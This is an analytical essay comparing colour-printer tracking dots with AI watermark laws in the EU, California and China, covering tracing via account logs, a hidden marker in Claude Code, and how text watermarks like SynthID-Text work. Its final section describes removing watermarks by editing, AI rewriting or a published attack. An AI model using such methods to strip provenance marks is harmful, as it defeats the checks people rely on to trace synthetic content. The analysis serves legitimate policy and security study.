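The Secret Service's public assurance was also loosely worded. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the agency, said in 2004 that it gained information from the marks "purely in [the case of] a criminal act". EFF (2005) understood this to mean counterfeiting cases, but leaking a secret document can also be a crime. Xerox supported the narrower reading when it said, according to Ramasastry, that the Secret Service had asked for information only when it suspected counterfeiting.

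EFF asked the Secret Service for records of any other use, such as identifying the source of anonymous letters, pamphlets or posters. The records it eventually obtained came from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which does not investigate anonymous pamphlets, so they could do little to show whether such uses had occurred.

### Forged tickets and other documents

The evidence of wider use comes from Europe. *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005) reposts an October 2004 news article in which a Dutch printer distributor described a visit from two police officers. The railway police suspected a gang of forging train tickets on a large scale. They had used the code on the tickets to identify the printer and wanted to know who had bought it. The distributor's records showed only which batch the printer had arrived in, so the officers left with sales information about roughly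 a hundred machines. The investigation was still open when the article appeared.

Whether this was function creep depends on how broadly one defines the original purpose. Tracing train tickets fits the purpose of catching counterfeiters but goes beyond protecting currency. Canon's spokeswoman suggested an even broader purpose when she told the reporter that customers could be confident its machines "can only be used to produce legal documentation". Nobody had published a definition of the purpose, so police and manufacturers could broaden it without breaking a promise.

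In response to the article, members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, on 27 October to name the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy, according to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004). They also asked how he was encouraging manufacturers to inform the public.

Europol expanded its use of the codes over a longer period. *Tracking dots in printers* quotes official papers on Europol's BITMAP service. In 2000 Europol was working on a register of counterfeit currency from "traceable colour copiers". By 2003 it had persuaded the Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, to fund a BITMAP intelligence centre. The planned database would hold decoded marks and personal data about people and companies connected with them, and member states were to supply all the BITMAP data they had. *Tracking dots in printers*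 reports that by 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros.

These papers are the best evidence of function creep. The register of 2000 was about currency, but seven years later currency accounted for less than half of the requests. The change may have been partly planned. The paper that went to the Council in 2003 described BITMAP as identifying processes used "inter alia [among other things], for counterfeiting banknotes". Europol had apparently left room for other uses by then, but the wording was so vague that the ministers may not have understood what they were paying for. The paper called the processes "offset", a term for printing from plates, although the marks came from copiers.

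The 2007 comparison is also weak evidence that Europol traced political leaflets, and nothing in the published material shows that it did. The history does not identify the documents, and forged passports or identity cards are more likely than leaflets to interest a European police agency. Document requests could also have overtaken euro requests because euro requests fell.

Outsiders had little chance of noticing the change. Europol's public report on the previous year's work mentioned forensic help to find the origin of devices used for counterfeits, but the mention was in a chapter on euro counterfeiting that does not name BITMAP (Europol, 2010).

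### The Reality Winner case

The dots became famous in June 2017 because of a leak. On 5 June The Intercept, an online news outlet, published scans of a top-secret report by the National Security Agency (NSA) about Russian hacking. Shortly afterwards the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Reality Winner, a 25-year-old government contractor in Georgia. In its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017), The Intercept said it did not know who had sent it the report.

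The scans showed the dots clearly enough for outsiders to decode them with EFF's tool. Fortune (2017) reported that Robert Graham, who runs Errata Security, read a serial number of 29535218 and a model number of 54. The model number is doubtful, because EFF never identified a column for it in the DocuColor grid. Quartz reported a date of 9 May 2017 and a time of 6:20 a.m. by the printer's clock. The technology site Ars Technica got the same date and time but gave the serial number as either 535218 or 29535218, according to Slashdot's *How a Few Yellow Dots Burned the Intercept's NSA Leaker*. Both serial numbers fit the grid, since DocuColor serial numbers vary in length.

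The FBI said that NSA print records and a search of desk computers had identified Winner, though many people concluded that the dots had led investigators to her. Special Agent Justin Garrick gave this account in a sworn statement supporting the arrest, *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017). The Intercept contacted the NSA on 30 May and gave it a copy of the report, and the NSA told the FBI on 1 June. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA found from its records that six people had printed the report. It then searched their desk computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. On 3 June Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report and mailed it to the outlet.

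Garrick did not mention the dots. Investigators had other leads, according to Mic's *The 'Intercept' faces criticism after arrest of suspected NSA leaker Reality Winner*. A reporter had told a government contractor that the document was mailed from Augusta, where Winner lived, and the contractor alerted officials.

The dots could still have helped identify the leaker, because the print records listed everyone who had printed the report but did not show whose copy reached The Intercept. The dots on the leaked pages encoded the printer and the minute of printing, which the NSA could have compared with its records. That would probably have narrowed the six people to one, even if nobody had emailed the outlet.

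Only the copy The Intercept gave the NSA could have helped in this way. Winner had confessed two days before the scans were published, so Graham's decoding came too late to matter. If that earlier copy was also a colour scan, the NSA could have read its dots. The Intercept could have prevented this by retyping the report. A reader's comment on Errata Security's *How The Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017) also suggested converting the scan to black and white with no shades of grey.

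The public record doesn't show that the NSA or the FBI used the dots to find Winner, but it doesn't rule this out. Garrick wrote that his affidavit left out some of what he knew, and he needed only enough evidence to justify an arrest. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so no trial examined how investigators had found her. Quartz's judgment that the dots were probably unnecessary is the most reasonable reading. TU Dresden went beyond the evidence when it attributed her arrest to the dots.

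### The argument from anonymity

Critics of the dots make an argument with four premises:

1. Printed pages carry speech that the law protects.
2. Anonymity protects people who say unpopular or dangerous things.
3. The dots take anonymity from everyone who prints in colour, in order to catch a few counterfeiters.
4. Governments and manufacturers did this without telling the public.

**Protected speech.** Ramasastry calls laser printers the modern form of the printing press. People use them to print protest signs and the membership lists of political groups. Printers add the dots to colour pages whatever their content, including political material. A defender of the dots can reply that most office printing has nothing to do with politics and that nobody has a right to print fake money. A better reply is that anyone who wants to avoid the dots can print in black and white, but this helps only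 people who know about the dots, and it means giving up colour, which matters for a poster.

EFF argues that people in many countries still rely on publishing and distributing their own anonymous material to take part in politics. Ramasastry imagines a foreign student in the United States who prints material protesting their home government. If US officials shared what the dots revealed with that government, it could punish the student on their return.

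One reply is that anonymity also protects forgers and blackmailers. Another is that the dots leave an author anonymous to most readers, since a neighbour who finds a leaflet has no access to sales records. But police have that access, and they are often the readers a dissident has most reason to fear. In 2008 EFF asked which other governments knew how to read the dots. *Tracking dots in printers* partly answers this by reporting that Ukraine and Turkey were among the countries that most often asked Europol for help, and that Russian police received BITMAP training with instructors from Europol.

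The usual reply to the concern that tracking dots threaten everyone's anonymity is that a serial number does not name a person. Police still need a record that connects the printer to a buyer, and the Dutch distributor did not have one. Someone who buys a used printer for cash may leave no record.

Linking a printer to its buyer is often easier than this suggests. Distributors may record their customers' names, and other buyers identify themselves by paying with a card or registering a warranty. In 2005 the British online shop dabs.com had never heard of the dots, but its spokeswoman said it could find a delivery address from a serial number, according to Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked*. Even the incomplete Dutch records narrowed the search from the whole country to about a hundred printers, few enough for police to check one by one.

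Some uses of the dots don't require a sales record. If two anonymous leaflets carry the same serial number, police know they came from the same printer, so a mistake with one leaflet can expose the author of both. An employer that suspects a leak can look up the serial number on its own equipment list and may keep records of who printed what, as the NSA did.

Tracking dots make a leaflet writer's anonymity depend on records that other people keep and that the writer can't inspect or delete. Critics usually overstate this effect by claiming that the dots remove everyone's anonymity at once.

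**Lack of notice.** UPI's *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005) quoted EFF attorney Lee Tien's complaint that government and industry "make backroom deals to weaken our privacy". Defenders can reply that counterfeiters would have avoided marked printers if they had known about them, and that no rule required manufacturers to tell customers. Some information was also public. A German product sheet for Xerox's DocuColor 5252, which EFF quoted in its 2005 request, stated that every copy carried a mark identifying the machine and that numerous governments had demanded this.

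A sentence in a German product sheet does little to inform people who bought a printer in Ohio. Secrecy may have helped police catch some counterfeiters before 2004, but it is a weak excuse for not explaining the system after newspapers had described it.

The argument strongly supports telling buyers about the dots and limiting who may trace them. Ramasastry asked Congress for such rules, covering when companies must hand over customer records and which governments and private parties may receive them. She noted that the government had asked companies to cooperate instead of using the usual subpoenas. The case for abolishing the dots depends more on how many counterfeiters they catch. Nobody has published that number, which makes it hard to justify marking every colour page.

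### What the law says

The leading US case on anonymous leaflets is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and signed some only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible. The Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. It held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers an author's decision to remain anonymous, and that Ohio could fight election fraud in narrower ways.

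*McIntyre* supports the premise about anonymity, but it does not settle whether the dots are lawful. Ohio required authors to print their names where every reader could see them, while the dots encode a number that can be linked to a name only through other records. The First Amendment also restricts the government, not private companies. Ramasastry writes that companies become agents of the state when they cooperate with law enforcement, but US courts usually require more than cooperation, such as coercion or strong encouragement. A challenger could cite Crean's recollection that governments were reluctant to allow sales of unmarked printers, but the central banks describe the tracing system as voluntary.

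The main official statement in Europe is the European Commission's answer to Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, signed it on 23 January 2008. He wrote that the Commission knew of no national or EU law specifically about tracking mechanisms in colour printers and copiers (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). The information in the marks was not necessarily personal data, he wrote, because it did not always relate to an identifiable person. Where it did, using it "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy and private life, and might also violate the right to data protection.

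Frattini had not found any violation, though some press coverage suggested he had. Canton (2008) wrote in the newspaper article *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* that the Commission was concerned that the printers were breaking European laws. The Register (2008) explained that Hassi's question had included no evidence of anyone using the dots to identify individuals. By then Europol, the EU's police agency, had been planning a database of such identifications for about five years, so it probably had that evidence.

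European law has since made it harder to argue that a serial number isn't personal data. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of getting the user's name from the internet provider. A printer's serial number is similar, because police may be able to get the buyer's name from a shop. If the serial number is personal data, data-protection rules would apply to the tracing, but they would not ban the dots, since they allow many kinds of police work.

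Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have passed a law that specifically requires or forbids the dots. Anzuoni writes that Japan's government was the first to require traceable codes. That is hard to reconcile with Armand's letter, which described the Japanese manufacturers' system as voluntary.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the dots are lawful. Few people are in a position to bring a case. US courts normally expect the person suing to show a real injury, and someone whose pages police have traced may never find out. A counterfeiter who does find out has usually also been caught with fake notes, so gains little by challenging the dots. The prosecution in Winner's case did not publicly rely on the dots.

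### Why exposure did not end the practice

Manufacturers kept the dots after journalists, EFF and the Commission drew attention to them. US officials knew about the dispute, since an email released to EFF shows them circulating Canton's column in March 2008 with the comment "FYI".

A comparison with Intel helps explain why the publicity had so little effect. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processors a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel first agreed to ship the chips with the number switched off, then left it out of its next generation of processors. Intel had announced the feature before it went on sale, and customers could buy chips from AMD instead. The serial number was also Intel's own idea, so the company could drop it without upsetting any government.

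Printer manufacturers had little incentive to remove the tracking dots. Competing printers had them too, so a dissatisfied customer had no clear alternative. Removing the dots would have pleased a few privacy campaigners but annoyed the central banks and police forces that wanted them.

Critics of the dots had no official decision to overturn, unlike opponents of the broadcast flag. The Dutch parliament and the European Commission could ask questions and express concern, but the arrangement did not depend on their approval.

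Outsiders' knowledge of the codes can also go out of date. Xerox eventually abandoned the grid EFF had decoded, according to Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York. Anzuoni tried the Dresden researchers' software on pages from two Xerox printers, a PrimeLink C9065 and a smaller DocuColor. It found no code on either, although ultraviolet light showed dots on the DocuColor page. EFF says some documents it obtained describe a newer kind of mark, which slightly rearranges dots the printer would have printed anyway.

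## What AI watermark laws require, and whether a mark can identify a user

Buyers of colour printers learned what the dots contained only after EFF decoded them. Laws on AI-generated content, by contrast, set out in public what a company's marks must do and sometimes what they must contain. The European Union, California and China all have such laws in force. None requires a mark to name the user, but California and China require an identifier that the company that issued it may be able to match to an account.

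### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the European market. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing. It does not mention users, serial numbers or times, so a hidden signal that meant only "AI made this" could satisfy it.

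The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The article leaves the choice of technique to the provider. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed rules for companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission has judged the code adequate, so signatories can show that they obey the law by following it. Companies that don't sign must still mark their output. Copier makers that turned down the central banks in the 1990s had no such duty.

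The code requires at least two marks on images, audio and video. The first is signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, with a digital signature that reveals any later tampering. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

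The code does not name a technology for the metadata, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use to record where a picture came from.

The code also requires signatories to time-stamp the signed metadata whenever the time is available to their system, a requirement that is not in Article 50(2). A picture marked under the code therefore normally records when the system made it, as a DocuColor page does.

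Users outside Europe get the marks too. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it is watermarking text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that add the watermark. On six older ones, it may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

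### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of it and became law on 30 September, with immediate effect (text in CalMatters, 2026). Anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California must put a "latent disclosure", meaning a hidden mark, in the images, video and audio that the system creates or alters. The Act does not cover text, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

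California specifies the contents of the disclosure in much more detail than the EU does. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

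The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer a visible label as well. SB 1000 removed both provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is authentic. The worry is reasonable, but without the label, viewers need software to learn anything from the mark.

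From 1 January 2027, a second bill, which CalMatters (2026) also reproduces, requires social networks, search engines and other platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect marks that follow widely adopted standards, tell users when a mark identifies content as AI-generated, and let users inspect the details. The platforms must not knowingly remove the marks. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly supply one that leaves out the disclosures.

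Starting in 2028, a 2025 amendment to California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires new cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed by default the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the date and time. The list does not include a serial number, so this data would identify the device's model but not the individual device.

The digital signature could undo that restraint. The Act defines a signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information, but it doesn't require manufacturers to use either one company key for every picture or a separate key for each camera. A company key would reveal only the brand, while a separate key would distinguish each camera from all others, as a serial number would.

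### China's labels and identity checks

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Four agencies issued them, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In many cases where content could mislead the public, providers must add an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture. They must also add an implicit label to the file's metadata, with a notice that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

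Platforms must check uploaded files for the implicit label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they describe it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only signs of AI, they describe it as suspected AI-generated content. In each case the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number, so a file can carry one number from the service that generated it and another from the platform that distributed it.

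Chinese providers probably also know who their users are. Rules in force since January 2023 require services that generate synthetic media to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card. A user may ask for content without the explicit label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

### What the marks contain

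| Mark | Source it identifies | Time | Identifier | Record that could lead to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow dots on a DocuColor page | One printer or copier | Date and minute | The machine's serial number | Sales record or office equipment list |
| California latent disclosure | Provider, system and version | Date and time | Unique identifier | Provider's account log |
| Chinese implicit label | Provider | Not required | Content number | Provider's account log, with a verified identity |
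| Claude's text watermark | Claude, with some probability | None | None | None that the watermark points to |

Claude's watermark is a pattern in its word choices that only someone with Anthropic's secret key can detect. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. This assurance depends on a design choice, since Anthropic could make the watermark traceable to an account by giving each account its own key.

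The California and Chinese marks have an identifier that changes with each picture, unlike a printer's serial number, which is the same on every page. Two pictures from the same account would have different numbers, and only the provider could tell that the same person had made both.

China's rules clearly describe a number that identifies the content. California's Act does not say what its identifier must be unique to. Morgan Lewis reads the identifier as identifying the content, which is the natural reading. A provider that instead used one number per account would let strangers link all of a user's pictures, much as they can link pages from one printer.

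### How an account log turns a provenance mark into a tracing mark

Suppose someone uses an online service called PictureBox to make a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, and posts it under a false name. The hidden disclosure in the image reads "PictureBox, version 3.1, 9 March 2027, 14:37:05, image 7F3A92C1, created by AI." Police, journalists and anyone else with the file can read this disclosure, which is half of the information needed to link the image to its maker.

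PictureBox's log shows that account 5521408 requested image 7F3A92C1, and its customer records link that account to an email address and a payment card. If police obtain those records with a court order, the card company can supply a name. The mark thus lets police trace the picture to a person, although nothing in the picture names anyone.

This step is usually easier than tracing a printer through sales records. An online service can automatically record the account with every request, and the user logs in when making the picture, whereas a printer's buyer may have sold it years before. The account holder can still be the wrong person, because someone may have borrowed the password, or the user may have sent the picture privately to a friend who then posted it.

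An exact time can be enough even without an identifier. Suppose PictureBox has 5 million equally active accounts and makes 100 pictures a second. A timestamp accurate to the second narrows the search to about 100 accounts. If the same anonymous person posts a second picture, its timestamp gives another list of about 100 accounts, and the right account is on both. The expected number of other accounts on both lists is

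99 × 100 / 5,000,000 ≈ 0.002,

so the two timestamps together almost always identify one account. Real users are not equally active, and heavy users would appear on many lists, so the provider might need a third or fourth picture. But the calculation shows why the time-stamp in the EU code matters for privacy, even though the code does not require an identifier.

A provider that keeps the pictures and text it generates may not need a mark, because it can search them for a match. It could instead keep only fingerprints, short numerical summaries that let a computer recognise a picture without storing the whole file. An early draft of the EU code required fingerprinting or logging where necessary, but the final version makes both optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

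Anthropic's assurance therefore covers only the watermark, which nobody can trace to a user. The company might still find a conversation by searching for its text, if it has kept a copy, and investigators could use the watermark to learn which company to ask.

Whether a watermark can identify a user depends as much on the log as on the payload. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the software might add a unique identifier to each picture, but no company has a record of which user made it, so the identifier is only a provenance mark. The same identifier becomes a tracing mark if an online service matches it to an account.

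### Limits on personal data in the marks

California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. The 2024 Act required a unique identifier in every mark, but it also restricted the handling of personal provenance data, which included any unique information about a device, system or service that was "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". Providers had to offer a free detection tool, but the tool could not display such data, and providers could not keep any they found in uploaded files. These limits covered the identifier itself if someone could connect it to a user.

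SB 1000 deleted that category and put limits on personal information in its place. California's general privacy law defines personal information broadly to include anything that someone could reasonably link to a person, even indirectly. The tool may now display personal information only if the person has expressly agreed to include it in the content. Before agreeing, they must see a warning that they cannot withdraw the information from copies already in circulation. The provider may use or keep personal information from files that people check only as far as the Act strictly requires.

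This leaves it unclear whether the tool must display the identifier or hide it. The tool must display "system provenance data", defined as data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. If PictureBox keeps a log that matches image 7F3A92C1 to an account, the number looks like personal information, which the tool must hide. If PictureBox deletes the log, the tool can safely display the number. A court or regulator may have to decide how easy the match must be before the number counts as personal.

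In a press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker promised that people could use the tools to determine where content came from "and, in many cases, who created it". Under SB 1000, the tools can identify only creators who have agreed to include their names.

California's limits apply mainly to the detection tool. They do not stop a provider from keeping a log of identifiers and accounts in the ordinary course of business, or regulate police requests for that log. The Act leaves that question, which Ramasastry had raised about printer records, to general privacy law and criminal procedure.

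The EU code encourages signatories to add richer metadata about a file's origin, but "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal details are strictly necessary, or the user asks for them, their inclusion must comply with data-protection law, and the code recommends storing them separately from the AI mark. A photographer could therefore add a name for credit without the AI mark itself recording who made the file.

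Much of this wording is only encouragement, but European data-protection law is binding. Under the *Breyer* judgment, an identifier that a provider can match to an account is probably personal data, so the provider would need a lawful reason to put it in a mark. This requirement would protect users more than printer users were protected in the 1990s, though police could still request the matching record in a criminal investigation.

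### Who may use the detectors

In the 1990s a government had to apply to the copier makers' association for a single set of the BITMAP software. The AI laws make detection much more widely available. California requires each provider's detection tool to be free and open to the public, except for reasonable limits to protect the system or prevent misuse. People must be able to use it without giving more personal information than necessary.

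The EU code also requires a detector, which in principle must be free. Freshfields explains that some smaller providers may charge for heavy use, but certain groups always get free access without volume limits. These include regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations.

Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to restrict text detectors to verified experts, because watermarks are less reliable in short passages. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, and eligible organisations include police forces, news organisations, universities and some businesses that must check their own output. Ordinary people can't yet use it to check whether Claude wrote a letter, but anyone can check a picture or other supported file with the company's free Content Checker.

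Police therefore get access that the general public lacks, though what they can learn depends on the mark. An officer who detected Claude's watermark in a text would learn only that Claude was probably involved. Anthropic warns that a person may have written the text and used Claude only to translate or proofread it. For marks that carry more data, IPTC quotes a rule in the code requiring signatories to include any additional information from the watermark or metadata in the detection results. If a European provider put an identifier in its marks, the detector would normally reveal it, subject to data-protection law.

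Checking a file against every company's detector is slow, so signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by sharing a detector or adding a public signpost that shows which detector to use. This will help fact-checkers check suspicious videos and help investigators identify which company's account logs to request.

### The hidden markers in Claude Code

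While Anthropic was preparing its public watermark, its Claude Code program was already sending the company a secret mark. Claude Code lets Anthropic's models read, write and run software on a user's computer. With each request, it sends the model background instructions, including a sentence that gives the date.

On 30 June 2026 a web developer published an analysis of that sentence under the name Thereallo. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, found that the program could change its punctuation to carry a hidden message. The code was active only if the user had configured Claude Code to send its requests through an address other than Anthropic's own. It then ran three checks:

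- If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.
- If the address was on a list of Chinese companies, resellers and other services, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with a curly one.
- If the address contained the name of a Chinese AI company, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, it used another character that looked much like an apostrophe. A fourth character meant that the address met both conditions.

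Two date formats and four apostrophes give eight combinations, so the payload was only three bits, compared with 120 positions in the DocuColor grid. Those bits described the user's set-up and did not contain a name or serial number. But the code Thereallo published shows that the same block of instructions could also include the user's email address in plain text, in which case Anthropic could have connected the flag to a person without checking a log.

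Most users were unaffected because they connected to Anthropic directly. The published code ignored the time zone unless the user had also set an address other than Anthropic's, although Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) implied that a Chinese time zone was enough to trigger the marker. The users it could flag included resellers as well as companies that route their employees' requests through an internal gateway.

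Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the discovery. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes him saying the marker was an experiment "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another, and Anthropic had accused several Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Shihipar added that the company had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that it was gone by 6 July.

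The stated reason is plausible because it closely fits the list of addresses. It explains why Anthropic wanted the information, but not why the company hid it. Thereallo argued that the program could have sent the same information openly, in a documented field. Resellers might then have changed their settings to avoid detection, but Thereallo considered the hidden version trivial to evade too, since a serious adversary could change the address or time zone, or edit the program. Printer manufacturers faced the same trade-off between warning honest customers and alerting counterfeiters.

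No law required the markers. The EU, California and Chinese rules all cover what an AI system produces, whereas these markers were in the requests that users sent to it. The tracker also predates the US export restrictions announced on 12 June, which Malwarebytes suggested might have prompted it. The code was in a version released on 2 April, and Shihipar dated the experiment to March. The known facts point to a private decision to protect the company's business.

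Belanger reported that Alibaba, one of the companies Anthropic had accused, responded to the discovery by banning its employees from using Claude Code at work, citing the risk of a back door. Unlike printer buyers, Alibaba had alternatives, since a company can switch coding programs fairly easily.

Thereallo's post appeared 89 days after the 2 April version. Outsiders decoded the printer dots more than ten years after the copier makers' shared tracing system was in operation, and about twenty years after Xerox's first mechanism, if Crean dated that mechanism correctly.

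Claude Code was easier to investigate than the printer dots because the whole mechanism was in a program on the user's own computer. Anthropic had disguised the lists of addresses with a simple code that Thereallo could reverse. EFF had no such program and had to work out the dots' meaning from printed pages.

Outsiders would probably take longer to find an account number in an AI watermark than in printer dots. Claude's models add the text watermark on company servers, so nobody can learn what it contains by examining a program at home, and only Anthropic has the key. Anyone with a C2PA reader can see what a picture's signed metadata contains, so users can verify that it does not name them, but for the text watermark they have to rely on Anthropic's word.

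## How AI watermarks are detected, removed and forged

Claude's text watermark works through word choice and adds no hidden characters. Anthropic adapted the method from SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Google also uses the name SynthID for its image, video and audio watermarks, which work differently.

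### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then normally uses a random number to pick one. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", either "grey" or "overcast" would fit. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 72% and "overcast" 28%.

SynthID-Text changes how the program makes this choice. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

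1. The program draws two candidate words according to the model's probabilities. Both may be the same word.
2. It combines the secret key with the four preceding tokens and uses the result to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key, preceding tokens and candidate always produce the same score.
3. It keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

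"Grey" might score 1 in this sentence and 0 in the next, because the preceding tokens are different. The method therefore doesn't favour either word overall, and "grey" still appears 72% of the time when averaged over all possible keys. Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by comparing user ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, some with it and some without. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

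A detector with the key recalculates the score of every word in a text and averages the scores. It doesn't need the model or the user's request. In unmarked text about half the words score 1, so the average is close to 0.5. Marked text has a higher average because the program kept the higher-scoring candidates.

How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. If the two candidates are the same word, the chance of a 1 is still 50%. If they differ, the chance that at least one scores 1 is 75%. With probabilities of 72% and 28%, the candidates differ in about 40% of draws, so the average score is

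0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The full method is a knockout tournament. With three rounds, for example, eight candidates compete in pairs, and each round uses a new set of scores. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Extra rounds give the detector more evidence per word, but each adds less than the one before because the earlier rounds leave less choice.

### How much text a detector needs

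Suppose the score averages 0.5 per word in unmarked text and 0.6 in marked text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over *n* words, chance typically moves the average by 0.5/√*n*, which statisticians call the standard error. The watermark's signal, measured in standard errors, is therefore

(0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (0.5/√*n*) = 0.2√*n*.

A detector that tolerates false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts has to set its threshold 2.3 standard errors above 0.5. It would then perform as follows:

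| Length of text | Signal in standard errors | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.4 | 18% |
| 200 words | 2.8 | 69% |
| 800 words | 5.7 | More than 99.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high in practice. A teacher who checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves would wrongly suspect about ten. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one, but the detector would then find only 40% of watermarked 200-word texts. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a detector that gives no answer when the score is uncertain, which keeps both false alarms and missed watermarks low in the cases it decides.

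The EU code's threshold of 200 tokens is about 150 words, which gives a signal of 2.4 standard errors in this example. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, defended the threshold by saying that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the limit with major providers, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). A detector would also miss most marks in much shorter passages, which may be a second reason for the threshold. But detection does not suddenly become reliable at 200 tokens. A 30-round system gets more evidence from each word than this example assumes, and some kinds of text give it much less.

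Predictable text is the hardest to mark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. Computer code has the same problem wherever it must be exact. If the average score in marked text falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the detector needs four times as many words for the same signal. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, so the watermark could become harder to detect as models improve.

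Editing also weakens the signal. Each score depends on a word and the four tokens before it, so changing one word can spoil five scores. If someone changes one word in ten at random, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the scores remain intact, and the detector needs nearly three times as much text. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Google DeepMind (2024) warned that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

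Another AI model could rewrite the text to remove the watermark. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that this might make the text worse, because nobody without the key knows which words carry the mark, so the second model would have to change many words (Raschka). That would matter to a novelist but hardly to someone producing spam. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that the simple average score used in detection is also vulnerable when the number of rounds increases, and they defeated the watermark in experiments.

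### Watermarks and signed metadata in pictures

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which adds the watermark after an AI model has finished the picture. One neural network, the encoder, makes slight changes to the pixels, and a matching decoder looks for those changes later. Because the encoder doesn't depend on how the picture was made, other companies can add it to their own generators. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners.

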